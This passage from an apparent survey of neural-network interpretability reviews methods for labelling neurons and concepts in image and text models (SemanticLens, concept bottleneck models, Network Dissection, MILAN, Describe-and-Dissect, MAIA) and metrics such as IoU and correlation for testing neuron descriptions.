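| CRP with reference images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
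| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with CRP than with any of the four rival methods, although they rated it the least clear. Those who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but were the most confident. The study is good evidence that people can use CRP to check for a known problem. But participants were asked about the border by name, so they never had to work out what a channel detected.

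### Matching neurons to a list of words

Looking at reference images is slow when a layer has thousands of neurons. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automated the step with CLIP, which places images and texts in a common space so that a photo of a dog lies near the word "dog". Their system, SemanticLens, takes the 30 or so images that most activate a neuron, crops them with CRP, and averages their positions in CLIP's space. It then scores each label on a preset list:

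match = similarity(neuron, label) − similarity(neuron, empty text)

The neuron gets the label with the best match, or no label if every match is too weak. The standard list covers colours, textures, animals, objects, scenes, plants and food, and users can supply their own.

The researchers examined the neurons that mattered for the class "ox" in an ImageNet classifier. Some had sensible labels, others matched "cart" or "wheel", and some matched nothing on the list. Inspecting this last group by hand, the researchers found neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which tend to appear in the dataset's photos of oxen. SemanticLens had the same vocabulary problem as TCAV, but it could identify the important neurons that its vocabulary didn't cover.

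The researchers then tested the finding on the classifier's behaviour. They generated images of a person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox, and the classifier included "ox" in its top five answers for more than half of them. Images with only one of the three features had much less effect. The researchers also examined 26 other classes and found none for which all the important neurons matched valid concepts. For "shovel", for example, the network relied on snow.

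A second case shows how incomplete the labels can be. In a network that detects melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues found neurons for red skin, plasters and rulers, none of which should affect a diagnosis. After they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer, accuracy on melanoma in clean images rose slightly, but adding a reddish tint to other images still reduced accuracy by more than 20%. Much of the network's sensitivity to red skin must therefore have come from elsewhere, perhaps from neurons with other labels or none. Only retraining the network on images with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints reduced the problem substantially.

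The labels were also of mixed quality. To test a label, the researchers generated 40 images of the concept it named and measured how strongly they activated the neuron. Scores range from 0, when no other label on the list produced a weaker response, to 1, when none produced a stronger one. With ImageNet's class names as the list, labels for ResNet50v2 averaged 0.75, compared with 0.06 for random labels. With a list of 1,344 parts, colours, textures and other concepts, the average fell to 0.45. For VGG-16 it was 0.39, while two rival methods scored 0.47 and 0.49.

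VGG-16 has many polysemantic neurons, which may explain its lower score. If a neuron responds to both turtle shells and guitars, averaging its images in CLIP's space gives a point between the two, and the nearest label may describe neither. The researchers suggest weighting the images unequally, which could reduce noise but would still represent both meanings with a single point.

### Predicting through named concepts

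Engineers can build a classifier that has to use human concepts, instead of looking for concepts in a finished network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines such a classifier as f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into scores for named concepts and f predicts the answer from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, g might score "bone spurs" and f would predict the severity of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct the score and see how the prediction changes. In the paper's experiments, these models made about as many errors as ordinary networks.

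The original version needed people to label every concept in every training image. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), this is no longer necessary, because models such as CLIP can score an image for any concept described in words. But CLIP's mistakes then become part of the training data.

A more serious problem is leakage, where the concept scores carry information about the answer that the concepts themselves do not contain. Suppose two bird species both have red wings, so the correct score for "red wing" is 1 for both. If g gives one species 0.9 and the other 0.7, f can tell them apart by checking whether the score is above 0.8. The explanation will cite red wings, even though both species have them. A user who corrects 0.7 to 1 may turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that, because of leakage, the score cannot be read as the probability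 that the concept is present.

Whether f can learn this trick depends on how the engineers train it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the three standard schemes. In independent training, f learns from the correct concept labels, so it can't learn to use the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. In sequential training, the engineers train g first, then train f on g's scores. In joint training, they train both together, which also pushes g to encode hidden, useful information in the scores.

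*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images and their classes, so a classifier that works only through the concepts should do no better than guessing. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but the label-free bottleneck, a popular CLIP-based design, leaked strongly because its final layer could infer the class from the exact values of the scores.

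Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would make the two red-winged species indistinguishable, but some leakage can remain. For instance, g could learn to output "red wing" for a species with brown wings if that helped f. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the usual training never forces a score to contain only its concept. It adds a requirement that the concept label be enough to predict the model's internal representation of that concept. For the two red-winged species, a label of 1 cannot predict both 0.9 and 0.7, so training would push the two values together.

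Removing leakage can also make a classifier less accurate, since a short list of concepts may not contain enough information for the task. Some designs therefore give f a second input that bypasses the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this second input can substantially reduce performance, but that keeping it provides a direct route for leakage.

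A low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as the information a predicted concept carries about the answer beyond what the concept's true value carries. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and two others scored about 0.1. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and ignores its concepts.

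### Bottlenecks that also give locations

Nguyen and colleagues also list as a limitation that the original bottlenecks' concepts apply to the whole image, so a score for "red wing" does not indicate where the wing is. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) addresses this with SALF-CBM, a bottleneck with a heatmap for every concept.

The method first uses GPT to list features that help to recognise each class, which gives 4,741 concepts for ImageNet. It then draws a red circle at each of 49 positions in every training image and uses CLIP to score how well each concept fits the circled area. A new layer learns to reproduce these scores from the activations of an existing network, giving a map for each concept. The model averages each map into one number, and a final layer predicts the class from these numbers. In the "sparse" version, the final layer uses only a few concepts for each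 class, which keeps the explanation short.

| Accuracy | Birds (CUB-200) | Scenes (Places365) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, sparse final layer | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| Label-free bottleneck, sparse | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| SALF-CBM, sparse | 74.35% | 46.73% | 75.32% |
| Original network | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| SALF-CBM, not sparse | 76.21% | 49.38% | 76.26% |

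Benou and Riklin Raviv conclude that interpretability need not reduce performance. The last row is weak evidence for this on ImageNet. The original network's last layer has 2,048 channels, and a linear layer that maps them to 4,741 numbers can preserve all their information. The final layer could then match the original classifier whatever the researchers named those numbers. The sparse result is more convincing because each class uses only a few concepts, but their exact scores could still leak information, as in the label-free bottleneck.

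Similar accuracy also does not make SALF-CBM an explanation of the original network, because two classifiers that are each right about 76% of the time could disagree on nearly half of all images. Achtibat and colleagues object to rebuilt models partly because they cannot explain the ordinary networks already in use, and partly because they need special designs, data or training. Engineers can respond by using the rebuilt model in place of the original, since its concept scores are the inputs to its own decisions. This works for someone designing a new system, but not for an auditor who has to examine an existing one.

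To test the heatmaps, Benou and Riklin Raviv compared them with human outlines of the main object in 4,276 images. SALF-CBM classified 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.0% for the next-best method and 71.3% for Grad-CAM. For this test, they replaced the concepts with class names, so the result shows that the model can locate a goose without testing whether it can locate the beak. The score is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because a faithful heatmap should miss the object whenever the network relies on the background.

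They also used the maps to correct an error. The model had classified a traffic light as a "parking meter", and the maps showed mostly concepts related to street signs at the lights. Raising "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that area produced the right answer. This is a convenient way to correct a prediction, but it is weak evidence that the maps are accurate, since raising concepts that count in favour of "traffic light" will raise its score.

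Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, tested whether individual concepts were located correctly. They used RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten classes in which people have outlined 18 attributes, such as horns and tails. Their model also produces a map for each concept, and training penalises maps that spread over the whole image. The models they compared it with don't produce maps, so they made maps for those models with Grad-CAM.

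| RIVAL-10 | Post-hoc bottleneck | CSS | SL-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classes | 90.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Correct concepts | 40.0% | 85.7% | 90.2% |
| Overlap between concept map and outline, as a share of their combined area | 4.7% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Share of the highlighted area inside the outline | 13.9% | 39.3% | 44.6% |

The paper says that SL-CBM locates concepts better than its rivals, but CSS, an earlier CLIP-based bottleneck, did slightly better on the standard measure of overlap. SL-CBM did better on the second measure, which does not penalise a map for covering only part of a concept. Even so, more than half of the area it highlighted was outside the concept's outline. A classifier can thus be right about the class 99% of the time and about the concepts 90% of the time, while most of the area its maps highlight lies outside those concepts.

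Zhang and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with the correct ones on a dataset of bird species. This reduced SL-CBM's errors but made the predictions of both competing models worse. Correcting the scores should have helped if the final layers used each score only as a measure of whether the concept was present. The competing models' final layers had probably learned to use other information in the scores, as f did with the two red-winged species.

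## Generating neuron descriptions from the inputs that activate them

SemanticLens gives a neuron the label that best fits the images it responds to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) had automated this labelling years earlier without CLIP, by checking whether a neuron is active where people had outlined a particular object. Later methods replaced the fixed labels with free text and then began to test the text on new images.

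### Matching activations to outlined regions

Network Dissection needs images in which people have labelled the pixels. Bau and colleagues merged several such collections into one called Broden, with 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each neuron, meaning a whole channel here, the method has five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
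2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the regions above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are in both the neuron's regions and the concept's by the number that are in either.
5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest score, as long as it is above 0.04.

This score is called intersection over union, or IoU. If a neuron's regions cover 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 1,500, with 400 in common, the IoU for "lamp" is 400 / (1,000 + 1,500 − 400) = 0.19.

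*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that 0.04 is a surprisingly low threshold, and that even the best neurons in the paper's examples reach only about 0.30. The scores are partly low by design. A neuron's regions cover about 0.5% of the total area, so a concept that covers 5% cannot score much above 0.1, even if every active pixel is inside it. The same low score can therefore belong to a good label or a very poor one. For a concept that covers only 0.5%, a score of 0.04 means that more than 90% of the active area is outside it.

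Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise scenes, then asked people to check Network Dissection's labels for its neurons. Raters saw 15 images with the neuron's active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For neurons with a clear human description, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels written by people. Early layers respond to fine patterns, for which Broden has few words. For example, Network Dissection gave the label "crosswalk" to a middle-layer neuron that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

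Network Dissection also provided evidence that single neurons are worth naming. When the researchers replaced the 256 neurons of one layer with random combinations that kept all the information, the method detected 80% fewer different concepts. This is compatible with annotators finding patterns in random directions of BERT, because they could accept any pattern they noticed, while Network Dissection requires a match with a concept chosen in advance.

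Network Dissection gives each neuron one label, so it cannot describe a neuron that responds to both turtle shells and guitars. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) therefore allows formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose the neuron's regions cover 10 squares, 5 on shells and 4 on guitars, and the images contain 10 squares of shell and 8 of guitar. "Shell" then has an IoU of 5/15 = 0.33 and "guitar" has 4/14 = 0.29, but "shell OR guitar" has 9/19 = 0.47.

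There are billions of possible formulas with three concepts, so the method keeps only the ten best at each length and extends those. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) tested this kind of shortcut against an exhaustive method. The shortcut missed the best formula in 33% of cases for one range of activation strengths in the DenseNet network. Formulas also still depend on outlined regions, so the method is suitable mainly for convolutional networks, as *CoSy* (2024) notes.

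### Free text that is specific to the neuron

Some neurons respond to relations that these formulas cannot express. Hernandez and colleagues describe one that is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone. The formula "grass AND animal" would not capture this, because hardly any pixel shows both grass and an animal. Their method, MILAN, labelled the neuron "grass around animals".

For each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, three people each described the highlighted active regions of its 15 exemplars in one sentence. A captioning model trained on these sentences estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the regions in a set of exemplars E with the phrase d. A second model, which takes no images as input, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the phrase whatever the neuron.

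Choosing the phrase with the highest p(d | E) tends to give safe answers. For a neuron that responded to text on screens, people had written just "text". MILAN instead looks for high pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

This is high when people would use the phrase much more often for this neuron than for others. But pure PMI also penalises common words such as "the", which leads to broken English. MILAN therefore considers only 50 phrases that the captioner finds likely, and ranks them by

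log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The table shows the effect with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Phrase | p(d \| E) | p(d) | PMI | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | 0.30 | 0.03 | 2.3 | −0.50 |
| text on screens | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 6.9 | −0.46 |
| screens text glowing | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 9.2 | −3.68 |

The captioner alone would rank "text" first, and pure PMI would rank the garbled phrase first. The weighted score ranks "text on screens" first, but only narrowly. "Text on screens" is a third as likely as "text" for these exemplars, so with a weight of 0.2 it must be more than 3⁵ = 243 times rarer in general to score higher, and it is 300 times rarer. MILAN therefore favours specific phrases only mildly.

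Hernandez and colleagues compared the descriptions with those of human annotators, using networks they had left out of the training data. Higher scores mean the descriptions are closer in meaning.

| Network and training images | Compositional | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
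| ResNet-152, objects | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The compositional method did worst, partly because it had a smaller vocabulary in this test and tended to produce complicated formulas. MILAN had an advantage because it had learned to write like the annotators. The annotators didn't agree much with each other. For these four networks, their descriptions of the same neuron had an average similarity of only 0.17 to 0.27. MILAN may have scored well partly by writing typical phrases. It used about 1,000 different words, while the annotators used 4,600.

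Some of its mistakes came from unfamiliar images. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and in other cases gave only vague phrases such as "similar color patterns". For a neuron that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, its description left out the cupcakes.

The descriptions were still accurate enough to be useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on photos, half of which had the name of the correct class written in the corner. When they tested it on photos with random and usually wrong names, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on photos without names. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while a similar procedure that ignored the descriptions gained less than one point. (The researchers used the misleading photos to decide how many neurons to delete.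 Without them, the gain was 3.1 points.)

In an audit, classifiers trained on photos with blurred faces still had 142 neurons that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on ordinary photos.

### Captions from general-purpose models

MILAN needs a large set of human descriptions, and Network Dissection needs outlined regions. CLIP-Dissect, published by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng in 2023, needs neither. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, describe how it works:

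1. Run a collection of photos through the network and record the neuron's activation for each.
2. Use CLIP to score how well each photo matches each word on a list, for example the 20,000 most common English words.
3. Choose the word whose scores rise and fall most like the neuron's activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations are 9 for a zebra, 8 for a tiger, 7 for a picket fence and 1 for a brown horse. CLIP gives high scores for "animal" to the zebra, tiger and horse, and for "stripes" to the zebra, tiger and fence. Both descriptions fit the zebra and tiger, but the method chooses "stripes" because the neuron responds strongly to the fence and weakly to the horse.

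CLIP-Dissect can still only choose from a list, and it ignores where in the photo the neuron is active. Bai and colleagues, who include both of its inventors, tried to fix this with Describe-and-Dissect, which has five steps:

1. Find the photos that most activate the neuron, and add crops of their most active regions to the collection.
2. Use BLIP, a captioning model, to describe each of the images and crops with the highest activations.
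3. Ask GPT-3.5 for five short phrases that cover what most of the captions have in common.
4. Generate ten images for each phrase with Stable Diffusion, an image generator.
5. Run these 50 images through the network and rank them by the neuron's activation. The winning phrase is the one with the best combination of high-ranking images and similarity to the original photos.

The last two steps can rule out a phrase even if it fits the original photos. They changed one neuron's description from "visual elements" to "colorful festive settings". But the test is much better at rejecting phrases that are too broad than ones that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to anything orange, generated images of piled-up oranges will all activate it, so "piles of oranges" may be chosen over "orange objects".

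Online workers compared descriptions from four methods. For each neuron, they saw the ten photos with the highest average activation, rated each description from 1 to 5, and chose the best.

| | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, ResNet-50 | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | 12.7% | 13.3% | 23.1% | 50.9% |
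| Average rating, ResNet-18 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| Chosen as best, ResNet-18 | 12.6% | 13.3% | 19.4% | 54.7% |

Describe-and-Dissect clearly describes these photos better, but this does not show that it describes the neurons better, because it generated its descriptions from much the same photos and the workers had no others to check them against. Bai and colleagues say that MILAN would probably have done better if the photos had been chosen by the neuron's highest activation at any one position, and that readers should take such comparisons "with a grain of salt".

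In a smaller study, adding the generated images raised the average rating from 3.84 to 3.97, so most of the method's advantage seems to come from better captions. On a single graphics processor, the method takes about 39 seconds per neuron, or 22 hours for a layer with 2,048 neurons.

### One neuron, four labels

Bai and colleagues also list each method's labels for the same neurons. One neuron in an early layer of ResNet-50 received these:

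| Method | Label |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | black |
| MILAN | nothing |
| CLIP-Dissect | darkness |
| Describe-and-Dissect | dark-themed imagery |

Three of the labels agree that the images are dark, and each reflects how its method works. Network Dissection chose one of Broden's eleven colours, "darkness" is a single common word, and "dark-themed imagery" is a summary of captions. MILAN's "nothing" may be what a person would write about a highlighted region that is completely black, though it looks like the worst label at first.

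The labels leave unclear whether the neuron responds to any dark patch, to a dark patch beside a bright one, or only to images that are dark all over. A researcher could find out by darkening parts of a bright photo and recording the neuron's activation, but none of the four methods does this.

Labels can also contradict each other. In an example from the workers' rating form, one neuron had the descriptions "blinds", "grid", "monochrome patterns" and "Red and white colored objects". Stripes or crossing lines might explain the first three, but the last is hard to reconcile with "monochrome".

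### The same approach for text

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, apply a similar procedure to any module that turns a text into a number. Their method, called SASC, runs every three-word phrase in a collection of texts through the module and gives a language model 30 of the 50 phrases with the highest responses. The language model proposes five explanations, and writes ten sentences that fit each explanation and ten that don't. The explanation score is

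(average response to fitting sentences − average response to other sentences) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the module's responses to the collection. If the two averages are 5 and 2 and σ is 1.5, the score is 2. SASC keeps the explanation with the highest score.

To test this, the researchers built 54 artificial modules that responded to known topics, such as mathematics or sports. They also ran the method without the scoring step, on text from an unrelated collection, and with random noise added to the responses.

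| Correct explanations | With scoring | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the relevant collection | 88% | 75% |
| Text from an unrelated collection | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the responses | 68% | 46% |

Testing the candidates was most useful when the original evidence was poor. Some incorrect descriptions were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory", but the description of a module that responded to ungrammatical text was just "language". These modules were easier to describe than real ones because each had been built around a short phrase.

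To test SASC on real modules, the researchers used directions in BERT that an earlier team had described by hand. SASC's explanations averaged 1.6 on the explanation score, compared with 1.0 for the human ones, and won 61% of the comparisons. This comparison favours SASC because it had chosen each explanation from five candidates by the same score. One human description was "Consecutive years, used in football season naming", while SASC's was "specific dates or months". A method that uses only three words at a time can hardly discover that the years belong to football seasons. Scores fell in BERT's later layers, where modules may depend more on context.

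Singh and colleagues also applied SASC to modules they had trained to predict the activity of small brain regions in three people listening to podcasts. For example, it produced the explanation "food preparation" for a region whose top phrases included "sliced cucumber" and "cut the apples". Around the same time, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of a language model from their activations on each word.

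### What goes wrong between the images and the words

All of these methods depend mostly on strong responses. Network Dissection discards 99.5% of activations, and MILAN's 15 exemplars would be 0.03% of a collection of 50,000 photos. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that relying on strong responses may give an incomplete picture and say they know of no good solution.

The models that write the text can also bias the descriptions. Captioning models learn from ordinary captions, which mention objects and actions more often than contrast or the position of an edge. For a neuron that seemed to respond to animal ears, Describe-and-Dissect left out the ears and described animals resting. For another, which probably responded to patterns of lines, it missed the lines because they were part of natural scenes. The method instructs GPT-3.5 to describe what "most, not necessarily all" of the captions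 share, so if seven captions mention turtle shells and three mention guitars, the description may omit the guitars. When the captions have little in common, the description may be as vague as "patterned items".

A caption can also describe the image accurately but miss what activated the neuron. MILAN sometimes described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Cropping reduces this problem but can remove information that matters. For one neuron, the crops suggested only "blue", while the full photos showed aquatic scenes.

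Bai and colleagues examined a classifier of satellite images in which Describe-and-Dissect labelled 42% of the neurons in one layer "fishing". Deleting all of these neurons did not change the accuracy for any class, and the researchers concluded that fishing was irrelevant to the task. Many of the neurons may instead never have activated. Every image would then tie for the highest activation, and a program might take the first photos in ImageNet, which show people holding a fish called a tench. The captions would accurately describe those photos but give no information about the neurons.

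### An agent that runs experiments

People who study neurons by hand don't stop at the first gallery. They form a guess, make images to test it and revise the guess. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, gave this job to GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could process images. Their system, MAIA, writes short programs that use a set of tools and reads the results before deciding what to try next. It can:

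- retrieve the 15 ImageNet photos that most activate the neuron
- generate new images from a written prompt
- edit an image, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse
- measure the neuron's activation for any image and show where it is active
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing about the current guess, to describe the highlighted regions

If the exemplars suggest that a neuron responds to bow ties, MAIA can generate one image of a pet wearing a bow tie and another of a child wearing one to see whether the wearer matters. It can then replace the bow tie with a plain shirt and check whether the activation falls.

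To compare methods, the researchers had GPT-4 write image prompts that fitted each description and neutral prompts that didn't. They generated images from both sets of prompts and measured the neuron's activation, which should differ greatly between the two sets if the description is good. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the neurons, using the same tools as MAIA. The table shows the average activations for ResNet-152, first for the fitting images and then for the neutral ones.

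| Part of the network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 7.23 / 3.38 | 7.28 / 3.53 | 7.83 / 3.16 |
| Block 1 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| Block 2 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 1.02 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.95 |
| Block 3 | 1.28 / 0.72 | 1.28 / 0.70 | 2.59 / 0.58 |
| Block 4 | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA did better than MILAN on average in all three networks they tested, and often about as well as the experts. In ResNet-152, nearly all of its advantage over MILAN came from the last block, whose neurons tend to respond to objects. In the first two blocks, no method's descriptions predicted the neurons' responses well, and images that fitted the experts' descriptions excited the neurons less than neutral images did. The experts described only a handful of neurons in each block, so this may be chance, but experiments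 didn't help much where the features were hard to put into words.

The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons that, like SASC's artificial modules, each had a short correct description by design. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Online judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time.

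MAIA also helped make a classifier less reliant on image backgrounds. The researchers trained a network on images in which each of four dog breeds usually appeared with a particular background, and tested it on images with different pairings. MAIA examined 50 neurons and chose 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A classifier using only those neurons was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for one using 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method.

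MAIA's experiments were sometimes flawed. Stable Diffusion and the editing tool sometimes produced the wrong image. For instance, when MAIA asked for a person to be replaced with a vase, the edit failed, and MAIA drew conclusions from the result. MAIA also tended to stop too early. In one case, it generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any exemplar had, then wrote a description of that one image without testing alternatives. The researchers conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision.

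### Several descriptions and counterexamples

A neuron with unrelated meanings can be given more than one description. MAIA is instructed to write a separate label for each concept. Describe-and-Dissect can return several of its five candidates, leaving out any that are too similar, as measured by CLIP, to one it has already kept. It gave one neuron separate labels for polka dots and metal textures. But the candidates all come from summaries of the same captions, so a meaning missing from the exemplars will be missing from every label.

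*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* instead builds on earlier work that divides a neuron's activations into ranges and looks for a formula for each. A neuron could then have one description for its strongest responses and another for its moderate ones. This addresses the dependence on strong responses, although the formulas still need outlined regions.

Counterexamples can show which part of a description matters. According to Bai and colleagues, the 2023 method FALCON looks for photos that resemble the exemplars but don't activate the neuron. If a neuron responds to a dog on grass but not to a similar dog on sand, the description "dog" is probably wrong. If a collection doesn't contain such a pair, an image-editing tool can create one.

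*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA. Its agent, SAIA, uses edited images as controlled counterexamples and can run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unlike MAIA, it can reuse the results of one experiment directly in the next and choose how to display them, which makes longer investigations easier.

*AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to name the features of sparse autoencoders for concept bottleneck models. The agent's instructions recommend trying one to three prompts or edits at a time. It must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds, but may stop as soon as it is confident. The number of counterexamples it tries therefore depends on its own confidence, which is risky because MAIA-style agents have been known to settle on a single striking image.

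## Testing whether a neuron description is true

A description of a neuron predicts which inputs will activate it. Researchers can test the prediction by collecting inputs, deciding which fit the description, and comparing those judgments with the neuron's activations. Whether the test exposes a bad description depends on which inputs they collect and how they count errors.

### Precision, recall and intersection over union

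Suppose that a neuron counts as active when its activation exceeds some threshold. Two ratios then compare the inputs that fit the description with the inputs that activate the neuron:

precision = (inputs that fit and activate) / (inputs that fit)

recall = (inputs that fit and activate) / (inputs that activate)

A third measure is Network Dissection's intersection over union (IoU), with inputs counted in place of pixels.

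Precision is low when the description is too broad, because the neuron then stays inactive on many inputs that fit. Recall is low when the description is too narrow, because many inputs that activate the neuron do not fit. IoU falls in both cases. So does the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. (Some papers treat the neuron as predicting the concept, which swaps the names "precision" and "recall".)

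Oikarinen and colleagues apply these measures to the imaginary neuron that is active only on cats and dogs, for which the right description is "pet". They use six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |
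| animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Pet" has the same perfect recall as "animal" and the same precision as "dog" and "cat". Only IoU and F1 identify "pet" as the correct description.

Real descriptions commonly err by being too narrow or too broad. If a neuron responds to turtle shells and guitars, the description "turtle shells" has perfect precision but low recall, because it misses every guitar. "Bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds. It has perfect recall but low precision, because the neuron doesn't respond to sitting birds.

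### Why rating exemplars measures only recall

In the most common human test, raters judge whether a description fits the images that most activate the neuron. Since all of these images activate the neuron, the share that fit is the description's recall. The test cannot rule out "animal" for the pets neuron, because a description that is too broad still fits every image. The online workers who preferred Describe-and-Dissect to its rivals did this kind of rating, as did the people who checked Network Dissection's labels.

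Another common test compares a description with one that a person wrote, as Hernandez and colleagues did for MILAN. This mostly measures agreement with the annotators, who had seen only exemplars. Oikarinen and colleagues also object that the test assumes a single correct wording, which may not exist for a neuron with several unrelated meanings.

### Testing the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 metrics can detect bad descriptions, using two checks inspired by the randomisation test for saliency maps. Both checks start from a list of which inputs contain the concept a neuron responds to.

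- In the missing-labels test, they remove each positive label with a probability of one half. This imitates a description that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many. This imitates a description that is too broad.

A reliable metric should give a lower score after either change. The researchers passed a metric if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. It had to meet this threshold both on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table gives the results on real neurons for some of the metrics.

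| Metric | Score dropped with missing labels | Score dropped with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |

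The five metrics marked "yes" were the only ones to pass. Two others gave mixed results, and eleven failed.

Three of the five measures do not need a threshold for the neuron or can use finer information about the concept. Correlation measures how closely the neuron's activations rise and fall with the degree to which each input fits the description. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the average from each set of numbers, so adding a constant to all the activations can change it. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff for "fits the description" varies.

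Most failures came from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. The description's accuracy, the share of images it predicts correctly, is 99.9%, because it is right about the 9,980 images that neither fit it nor activate the neuron. The correct description would score 100%, only slightly higher. IoU ignores those 9,980 images, so it is 1 for the correct description and 0.5 for this one. Sparse autoencoder features are active on very few inputs by design, so a metric that fails on rare concepts is especially unsuitable for them.

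Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The researchers also checked how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, mostly for neurons in a network's last layer, where the correct description is known. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation scored 0.88, IoU and F1 each scored 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision did almost as well as IoU despite failing the missing-labels test, probably because most of the wrong descriptions were about something else entirely rather than slightly too narrow.

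### Asking people about more than the exemplars

Measuring anything except recall requires labels for inputs that do not activate the neuron, which far outnumber those that do. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that labelling a standard set of ImageNet photos for one description of one neuron would cost about $600 with three raters per photo.

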